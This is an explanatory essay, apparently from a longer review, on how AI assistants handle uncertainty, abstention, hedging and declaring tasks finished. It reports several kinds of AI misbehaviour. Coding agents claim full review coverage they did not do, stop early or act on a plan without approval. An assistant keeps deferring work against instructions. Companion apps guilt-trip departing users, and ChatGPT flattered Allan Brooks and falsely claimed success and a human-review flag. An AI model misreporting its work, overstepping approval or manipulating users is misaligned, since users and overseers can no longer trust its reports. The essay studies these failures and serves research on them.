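The weakest part of this argument is the step from tests to training, because a benchmark doesn't change a model by itself. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers optimise for leaderboards, but don't measure the effect. Developers seem able to resist this pressure, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini with a slightly lower accuracy score and far more abstentions than the older model.

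The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the 1-or-0 score is itself the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards often worsen calibration and increase the rate of wrong answers, because they don't penalise guessing.

The argument is also limited to questions with one right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case, because it depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the user had in mind. The definition applies even less to the biochemist's conversation.

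### Rewarding abstention and calibrated confidence

Some benchmarks have already changed their scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience and FACTS as tests that account for abstention, and recommends reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy. It also warns that a high abstention rate isn't enough, because a model with poorly calibrated confidence isn't really abstaining below the threshold.

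Moon's experiments illustrate this warning. He gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But the models were responding to the suggested reply rather than to the stakes. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

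This wasn't only because the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct. If that probability is 70 percent, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. Yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. Similarly, Handler and colleagues' models usually chose an option on the medical exam questions where none was correct. *I-CALM* (2026) also tries to change behaviour through the prompt, by stating payoffs and encouraging humility. According to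 Moon, its results depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a second term to the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then earns 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and the result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

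p - [p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q²]

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For example, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60 percent, but only 0.20 by claiming to be certain. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But it learns to guess and state low confidence rather than abstain, because even an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, and abstaining earns nothing.

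The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose a correct answer earned only 0.5 instead of 1, with the same Brier penalty. On a hard question with p = 0.3, an honest attempt would earn 0.15 - 0.21, or -0.06, on average. A model could earn 0 instead by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. On easier questions, where p is above 0.5, an honest attempt would still have a positive expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Poorly designed rewards reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions, and even sounder ones could make models lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

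Other recent methods differ in what they treat as the model's confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) avoids stated confidence, which it describes as unreliable, and samples several answers to each question. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with one another and wrong answers for disagreeing. This brings internal confidence closer to accuracy, but a reader who sees a single plain answer won't benefit unless its wording also reflects that confidence.

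*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) may be more relevant to exploration. It points out that standard rewards can lead a model to favor a single output, and proposes training it to produce a distribution of answers. A biochemist would probably find three explanations with rough probabilities more useful than one explanation marked "60 percent".

### Reasoning that continues after the answer settles

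Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often with remarks like "wait, let me reconsider", which can make them seem open to changing their answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer was still open during this reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once, which showed when its answer last changed.

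For Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. But these figures cover one model and combine very different tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases where the answer never changed, ignoring brief flips, and includes two larger models from the same study.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
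|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| Maths with numerical answers | 23.5 | 37.5 | 14.6 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 80.2 | 97.3 |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8 | 100 | 96.1 |

On maths problems, the answer usually did change. The overall figure is low largely because models almost always kept their first choice in tool selection. So the title fits only some of the tasks.

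Someone forced to give an answer may still be undecided. If someone repeatedly interrupted the biochemist to demand her best guess, she might say "clumping" every time while still seriously considering the dye. Checking an answer is also useful even when it turns up no reason to change it. To show that a question was already closed, researchers need to know how confident the model was, as well as which answer it would have given.

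Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Reasoning Theater*, using two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer and its probability from the model's internal activity. They compared these predictions with those of another language model that read only the written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the model reading the text could, while the written reasoning continued as if the answer were still undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and from its written reasoning at a similar pace, although GPT-OSS showed a larger gap between the two.

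Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in replies where the probes showed large shifts in belief. Such moments are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although they didn't reliably appear at the point where the belief shifted. Length is much weaker evidence, at least on easy questions, where stopping early cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent with similar accuracy.

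Both studies used tasks with a limited set of answers or an easy way to compare them. Nobody can force a brainstorming session to produce one answer in the same way, because several explanations may be worth keeping. The results still suggest that visible deliberation is a poor substitute for telling the user which possibilities remain.

### Too many hedges and too little doubt

Many users would object that assistants already hedge too much. The complaint goes back at least to InstructGPT, which gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and recent evidence supports it. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguishes genuine expressions of uncertainty, which limit a claim or point to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which includes general remarks about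 how complex a subject is.

The models' essays contained about twice as many markers of performed hesitancy per sentence as those of either human group (0.114, compared with 0.057 for experts). They contained slightly fewer markers of genuine hesitancy than the experts' essays and more than the non-experts'. The models left the question open at the end of 24 percent of their essays, compared with 2.7 percent for experts. On the face of it, these results are the opposite of premature closure.

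The prompt probably accounts for some of this, because it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human authors had no such instructions when they wrote their essays for magazines and websites. Bakhshi also used a language model to label the essays and didn't formally check its labels against human ones. Still, the result will be believable to anyone who has asked an assistant a simple question and received a paragraph of qualifications.

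An assistant can easily hedge too often on correct answers and too rarely on wrong ones. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and hedges on 30 of them at random. On average, 24 hedges will fall on correct answers and 6 on wrong ones. Users can then complain about both the 24 needless hedges and the 14 wrong answers that came with no warning. If the developer doubles the number of random hedges, the missing warnings fall to 8, but the needless hedges rise to 48. Cutting hedges does the reverse, so the developer can reduce both problems only if the assistant gets better at hedging on the answers that are wrong.

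If a hedge gives little indication of whether the answer is right, raters are reasonable to mark it down. But the assistant may then learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty, including informative ones, as Movva and colleagues warned. Liu and Cohan found that different hedges mean much the same thing, as one would expect if no part of training rewards assistants for distinguishing between them.

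The experiments on reward models mostly used general hedges, such as "I'm not entirely sure", or a bare confidence score. Neither gives the biochemist anything to check. "Clumping, unless the dye was fresher on the second day" also expresses doubt, but it includes a specific alternative that the biochemist could test. Raters might well like that reply, and reward models might score it quite differently from a general hedge. Researchers could test this by repeating Fein and colleagues' comparison with three versions of the same explanation: one stated plainly, one with a general hedge, and one with a specific alternative.

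## Declaring a task finished and ending a conversation

An assistant can report a task as finished when it isn't, and it can try to end a conversation that the user wants to continue. Several separate habits explain assistants' behavior better than one general pressure toward closure, which should make the opposite behaviors rare. Recent models frequently present unfinished work as complete, but coding agents also often keep working well after they have fixed a problem, and chat assistants end many replies by offering to do more.

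### Wrapping up with room to spare

Agents are language models that work through long tasks by running commands and by reading and editing files. Everything an agent reads or writes takes up space in its context window, so a long task can fill the window. In September 2025 the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition saw the model begin to summarise its work and make quicker decisions near the limit. The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it still had plenty of space, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

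Cognition's workaround is also the best evidence about the cause. Cognition switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. The model had no more usable space than before, so the shortcuts apparently depended on how much space it had reason to expect. Cognition gave no figures, and the workaround was a product fix rather than a controlled experiment.

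Sonnet 4.5 still improved Devin overall. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports gains of 18 percent in planning and 12 percent in tests of whole tasks. A model can therefore get better at finishing work and still tend to stop early in one situation.

An engineer at Anthropic ran into the same behaviour while building a system for long coding projects. The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. This wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineer had to use context resets, where the system clears the window, starts a new agent, and gives it a note on the state of the work and the next steps. Resets use more tokens and take longer, and they only work if the note contains everything the next agent needs.

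Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", according to the same engineer, who then dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight". Neither account includes measurements. However, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gives models long autonomous tasks, often found Opus 4.5 stopping right before it ran out of context. Anthropic's system compacted the context automatically and Greenblatt used his own tasks, so both reports could be accurate.

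### Stopping for no good reason

Greenblatt describes a broader tendency in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to stop early on large, difficult tasks. The models skipped substantial parts of the work and gave reasons for stopping that made little sense. In some cases, the model checked the exact stopping conditions he had set, found that they weren't met, and stopped anyway. He used a version of Opus 4.6 with a million-token window, and it often stopped well before the window was full.

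One possible cause Greenblatt gives is a length penalty, where training deducts some reward for longer or more expensive runs. Another step is then worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the reward by more than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step, and an agent that is making a program faster can expect another step to add 0.006. Continuing would lower its reward by 0.004 on average, so training favours stopping, even though a user who has left the agent running overnight would gladly take the improvement. Greenblatt points out that his tasks tend to be longer than training tasks and that progress on them is harder to measure, so a penalty that works well in training could be badly wrong for his work.

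Another possible cause is a habit carried over from shorter contexts. If many training runs ended when the context window filled up, a model that wrapped up beforehand would have scored better than one that was cut off. It might still wrap up early when compaction is available or the window is five times as large. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) made a related guess that Sonnet 4.5 summarised so readily because Anthropic had trained it to work inside Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

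Early stopping could also come from ordinary unreliability, since one mistaken decision to stop ends the run, while a mistaken decision to continue wastes only one step. An agent that wrongly decides it is done 2 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of getting through 100 such decisions without stopping early, and an 82 percent chance of getting through ten. That would explain why agents stop early in long tasks and do so less when someone splits the tasks into pieces. Greenblatt doubts that it explains most cases, because he had told the models very firmly to be thorough and had never seen one that was unreasonably thorough.

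When several agents take turns on a project, the idea that it is finished can also spread between them. Greenblatt saw agents write in a shared document that the whole project was complete, after which later agents read this and accepted it despite evidence to the contrary. (Lin and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, when summaries of a conversation made open ambiguities sound settled.)

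These observations come from one experienced user, who gave no counts, and the proposed causes are guesses about training that Anthropic hasn't described in detail. A researcher who works on AI weather models replied to Greenblatt with the opposite complaint. When an agent running on Opus 4.6 proposed a plan and asked for approval, the researcher wrote "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to start.

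### Unfinished work reported as complete

An agent that stops early may annoy the user without deceiving them about what it did. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project from idea to results. It stopped after about 65 seconds with a hypothesis and no experiment, and said it had completed the first stage and was ready for the next instruction.

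Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents deceive users about how much of a task they have completed. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs for errors. The prompts asked each agent to report the scope of its review. The researchers then checked the record of the agent's actions to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

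Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. The table shows six of the models, and its last three columns are percentages of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews (% of runs) | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
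|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

Fable 5 was the most thorough of all twelve models, but when it missed files, it claimed full coverage about three-quarters of the time. Grok-4.6 was much less thorough and rarely claimed full coverage, but it usually didn't mention the gap. Thoroughness and honest reporting therefore seem to be largely separate. An experiment with subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task, supports this. Requiring six of the models to use subagents raised coverage, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

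The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete and someone still had to finish it.

Each collection fitted within every model's context window, so a lack of space can't explain the missed files. Misjudging the remaining space could still have contributed, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, which doesn't look like a last-minute rush.

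The percentages don't show how often this happens in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged whether each report claimed full coverage, although measuring which files an agent had opened needed no judge. On an easier test, Opus 4.8 summarised a ready-made record of a coding session with hidden failures and left out the failures only 3.7 percent of the time.

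Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap. Or training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so they never learned the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. OpenAI gave the first explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. So either this training doesn't carry over well from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or other rewards outweighed it.

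*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. This contradicts one explanation of false claims, which holds that they should become more tempting as work gets harder because claiming completion still takes little effort. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8 percent of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they are done. Language models asked to judge these runs often took the confident closing message as evidence of success. If developers use such judges to provide rewards, an agent could earn them just by ending with a confident message.

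### Agents that carry on after solving the problem

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines stopping too early and stopping too late as separate faults. In premature termination, an agent stops before meeting the task's requirements. In a "termination miss", it produces its final answer and then keeps reasoning or calling tools.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents continue after they have solved a problem. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version to find when the code first became correct. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of ten more steps after its first correct fix, or 54 percent of the run. GPT-6 Luna took six more, or 36 percent. Laguna-XS.2, a smaller open model, took 57 more steps.

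Most of the extra steps had a purpose. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents used 48 to 63 percent of them to run tests and other checks, and another 15 to 29 percent to look through the code. An agent that can't see the official tests has good reason to check its work. But in 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

Greenblatt argued partly from never having seen excessive thoroughness, and these results weaken that argument a little, although running a few extra tests is reasonable. They don't contradict his reports of early stopping, because lag can be measured only when an agent reaches a correct fix, and an agent that quits before solving the problem never does. Qwen3-Coder, for example, ended with a correct fix on only 44 percent of the Python tasks, and its lag doesn't show how many of the other runs it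 abandoned too soon. The results do rule out the simple explanation that agents stop as soon as they have something to hand in.

### An assistant that kept pushing to ship

A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly had a longer argument about when to stop with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work. The developer was using it to plan releases of a free software tool. There was no deadline, and the plan was to fix every known problem in the current release. The assistant kept proposing to ship now and move some fixes to the next version, which didn't exist. In one message it accurately quoted the instruction not to defer anything and still listed items as "acceptable to defer".

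Cowork searched about six weeks of chats and found more than a dozen such proposals. The count is therefore not independent, but the quoted messages show that forgetting can't have been the only cause. A separate agent with its own context also made such a proposal, while noting that the rule excluded one of the options it offered.

When the developer then asked the assistant to explain itself, it said it had felt a self-imposed "velocity pressure" to deliver something runnable. On another occasion it called its habit of moving work to an imaginary release "sleight-of-hand". Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review.

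Such explanations are weak evidence about causes. A model can't inspect the numerical weights that produced its behaviour, so when someone asks why it did something, it writes an explanation that fits. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, in work the developer cites. In one experiment, they gave models sample questions where the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. The developer also partly assumed the answer by asking what was causing the model to keep applying "velocity pressure".

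The developer knew about this problem and asked the model to label each statement as something visible in the transcript or as a guess about its reasons. Statements of the first kind can be checked against the transcript. The model also rejected the developer's theory that models pay too much attention to the end of a long conversation, so it wasn't agreeing with everything, but the theory it offered next could still be wrong.

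An AI review of the transcript in a fresh chat found that nearly every reply delivered a finished piece of work and then proposed another action for approval. The developer called this "continuation pressure" and now considers the urge to ship a special case of it. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft, thought the model "can't leave a loop open" and assigns unfinished items to an imaginary next release so that they no longer count as open. The same transcripts therefore support both a pressure to continue and a pressure to close.

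### Telling users to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit described Claude telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects some of these reports. One user got the message for the third time in a night, and another got it at about 8:30 a.m., with a suggestion to resume "in the morning". Some users found the reminders thoughtful and others irritating. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

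"Character tic" suggests a quirk rather than a deliberate feature, but doesn't explain its origin. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, pointed to the training text, which contains a great deal about people sleeping at night. This explains why the phrases come easily, but not why people were complaining about Claude in particular, since other assistants must have learned from similar text. The difference seems more likely to come from something in Claude's later training.

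Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI lab, suggested hidden instructions as an explanation. Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its chat apps in *System Prompts*, which includes those for Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026. The section on wellbeing doesn't mention sleep, but it includes an instruction to care consistently for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which a model could overapply. The published text also mentions a reminder that Anthropic may add to the user's message in long conversations, without giving its wording. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, concludes that other important parts are unpublished too, though he relies partly on what Claude told him. Hidden instructions remain possible, but nobody has produced one about telling users to go to bed.

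The prompt could at least help explain the wrong times. Claude's apps provide the current date at the start of each conversation. If nothing updates this information, a user who returns to an evening chat the next morning might still appear to be up late.

Derikiants also proposed that a nearly full context window prompts phrases like "good night". That would make the reminders a conversational form of context anxiety. If so, they should become more common as a chat fills its window, and someone could check this with saved conversations. The timing doesn't fit especially well, because Anthropic reported that context anxiety had disappeared with Opus 4.5, months before these complaints reached the press. But Anthropic was describing coding projects rather than late-night chats.

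Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks this unlikely because Claude doesn't receive data about a person's usage and Anthropic had just arranged a large increase in capacity. The first reason is not very convincing, since a model can see how long the current conversation is, and long conversations take more computing power to process. But there is no direct evidence for the theory, and an employee has publicly called the behaviour a flaw, which counts against it. It would also be strange for an assistant designed to save computing power to be allowed to end replies by offering more work.

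A user can ignore a sleep reminder, but some Claude models can end a chat. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* reports that Anthropic gave Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability as a last resort in rare cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic introduced it as part of its work on model welfare, the question of whether a model's own interests might matter. Because the company built the ability on purpose and restricted it to extreme cases, it isn't evidence that the models are generally inclined to end conversations.

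### Replies that keep the conversation going

Many ChatGPT users have the opposite complaint. They object to replies that end by offering another task, such as turning the answer into a table or a checklist, and some say the offers continue after they ask ChatGPT to stop. Soto and the O'Reilly developer had the same trouble with "want me to" endings in their own work. Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5 includes an instruction to pause only when the work needs the user, and then to ask and stop "rather than ending on a promise".

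Human raters are not an obvious source of the habit of ending with a follow-up question. In the Chatbot Arena data that Findeis and colleagues analysed, responses that ended this way were slightly more likely to lose the vote. The habit could come from supervised examples, or from rewards based on how much people use the product, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell.

An assistant can also close a question by offering to continue. Suppose it tells the biochemist that clumping explains her result and asks whether she would like it to draft the methods section. The assistant is treating the explanation as settled, and if she accepts, the different batch and the fresh dye will probably not come up again. Counting follow-up questions would miss this, because the total would include both offers like this one and questions that invite another explanation.

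Companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners, seem to try more deliberately to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. About two in five replies to a goodbye used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people engaged up to 14 times as much after they had said goodbye. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics. So a language model doesn't have to resist a goodbye, and the company's aims for the conversation probably matter a good deal. Claude's published instructions tell it not to ask a departing user to stay.

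People aren't good at ending conversations either. In *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, Mastroianni and colleagues (2021) studied 932 conversations, some with friends or family and some between strangers, and asked participants when they had wanted the conversation to end and when they thought their partner had. Conversations almost never ended when both people wanted. On average, the length people wanted differed from the actual length by about half the length of the conversation, and people had little idea what their partner wanted. The researchers call this a coordination problem because solving it requires information that people normally keep to themselves.

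Deciding when to end a conversation is easier for an assistant than for a person, because the assistant has no other commitments, so only the user's wishes matter, and the user can leave without being rude. But the assistant still has to guess those wishes, and ordinary human conversation provides few examples of good timing. Any assistant can therefore be expected to mistime some endings, with or without a pressure toward closure. A reminder to sleep at 8:30 in the morning is harder to explain as a wrong guess, especially when it is the third such reminder.

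### One pressure or several habits

Soto makes the best case for a single cause. She thinks the model finishes everything it can except the conversation, which would explain why it completes a piece of work and then offers to do more. Single-turn ratings could encourage this pattern, because raters see whether a reply looks complete but not whether the conversation goes on too long.

However, an assistant that reminds a user to sleep is trying to close the one loop that her account leaves open. The research agent that stopped after its hypothesis left most of its task openly unfinished, and Grok-4.6 usually passed over the files it missed without claiming to have read them. The idea can be stretched to cover these cases, but then it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

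The behaviours also respond to different changes. Making the context window look larger stopped Sonnet 4.5 from taking shortcuts. Using subagents improved the coverage of file reviews but did not make the reports honest. An app's design seems to affect how it handles a goodbye. If each habit has its own trigger, developers may have to find and fix the habits one at a time.

Some evidence points the other way. The O'Reilly developer wrote a rule that told the assistant to end at a resting state, with nothing proposed and nothing waiting for approval. The familiar endings disappeared, but in a separate project the developer found the same pressure in places the rule didn't cover, as would be expected if the behaviors had a common cause. However, the trial was small, and the developer had spent weeks looking for the pattern and admits to being unable to separate the rule's effect from their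 own habit of steering around the problem.

Developers could better test for a general pressure toward closure by training a model, using only file reviews, to admit which files it hasn't read. They could then measure whether it changes how often it answers underspecified requests too early, stops long tasks before they are done, and tells people to go to bed. If only its file reports improve, the case for a general pressure becomes much weaker.

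## Early conclusions and announced breakthroughs in research

When a coding agent falsely reports that a task is finished, someone can usually find out by running the code. A false report of a discovery can go uncorrected for much longer, because the user may not know how to check it. An assistant can also harm research in a less noticeable way, by keeping an explanation after the evidence contradicts it.

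### Allan Brooks and the formula

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain it. After about 300 hours of conversation over three weeks, he believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the conversation from his chat history. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

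On the first day, Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It soon described a vague idea of his about numbers and time as "revolutionary". Brooks hadn't finished high school and doubted this, so he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

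Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote some real programs to crack encryption and claimed success even though they made little headway. Brooks then sent warnings to security experts and government agencies. Only a mathematician at a US agency replied, asking for evidence. The reporters showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who said it mixed precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. Brooks didn't know enough mathematics to notice the problem.

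Eventually Brooks described the discovery to Gemini, Google's assistant, which called the chance that it was real "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted the truth after a long exchange. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, ChatGPT then told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no way of doing. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, as Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine*.

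The reporters also gave excerpts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each model write the next reply. Both went along with the claimed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Gemini had been more sceptical when Brooks consulted it himself, but he had given it the whole story in one message, with no earlier replies calling the idea revolutionary. The reporters' test was informal and used fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but its results fit the experiments in which an assistant's early answers persisted. They suggest that the earlier conversation mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

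### Praise and verdicts

ChatGPT praised Brooks and also told him that the question of whether his mathematics worked was settled. It could have praised him without settling that question, for example by saying "You have an unusual way of looking at numbers". Near the end, it told him "The work is sound", which implied, without complimenting him, that there was nothing left to investigate.

The verdicts probably misled Brooks more than the praise did. He was sceptical of the word "revolutionary", and his dozens of reality checks were mostly meant to find out whether the claims were true. An honest answer to one of them, however complimentary, might have ended the episode, as Gemini's answer did. The praise may have given him a reason to continue for 300 hours and to hope that the verdicts were right. Nobody can confidently separate the two effects, because there is only one transcript and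 it contains both praise and verdicts throughout.

The usual explanation from training fits the praise better. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, pointed out that human ratings shape these models and that users tend to like being told they're great. A user who asks whether he is deluded has at least asked for something else. (A rater in his position might still prefer to hear that he isn't.)

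Some people may believe a false verdict without being flattered. *A tentative top-level ontology of people believing false things due to LLMs*, by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, separates distorted thinking brought on by a chatbot from ordinary false belief. Many people regard ChatGPT as an authority and have never heard that it makes things up, so they can believe it about a breakthrough as they would believe an encyclopedia. Brooks is hard to place in either category, because a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, while the therapist who treated him afterwards didn't think he had been psychotic.

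Counts from chat logs mostly measure praise and agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that more than 85 percent showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique. Neither category isolates the messages that declared the mathematics correct.

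*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of 391,562 messages, from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages, for example by telling someone that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". This code comes closer to capturing declared breakthroughs, but it still combines claims about the person with claims about the idea.

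The true figure may be lower. In a check on 280 randomly sampled messages, each judged against one of the codes, the labelling model found a match in 49, while a majority of human raters found one in only 25. The check pooled all the codes, so the error for grand significance could differ. The participants also came forward because their conversations had gone badly, so the logs don't show how often an ordinary user is told that an idea will change the world.

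One result complicates the idea of a general pressure toward closure. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that claimed grand significance than after other messages, even allowing for how far into the conversation the messages came. An announced breakthrough settles one question but creates further tasks. ChatGPT followed its verdict on Brooks's mathematics with business plans, equipment to buy and officials to warn.

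### What an announcement is worth

Suppose that 1 idea in 1,000 is a real advance, and that an assistant announces a breakthrough for 90 percent of real advances and 30 percent of other ideas. Out of 100,000 ideas, it would announce a breakthrough for 90 of the 100 real advances and 29,970 of the 99,900 others. A user who hears the announcement would therefore have about a 0.3 percent chance (90 in 30,060) of having made a real advance.

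The announcement isn't worthless, since it triples the odds:

odds after the announcement = odds before × (0.9/0.3)

The odds of a real advance were tiny to begin with. A higher share of real advances would help, as would an assistant that is better at telling them from false ones.

| Real advances among the ideas | Other ideas that get announced | Chance that an announced idea is real |
|---|---|---|
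| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

All four rows assume that the assistant announces 90 percent of real advances. The numbers are invented, but they show why asking again doesn't help much. Each independent announcement would triple the odds that the advance is real, so seven would raise the chance from 0.1 percent to about 69 percent. Brooks got more than 50 reassurances, but they came from the same model in the same conversation, so most of them added almost no evidence.

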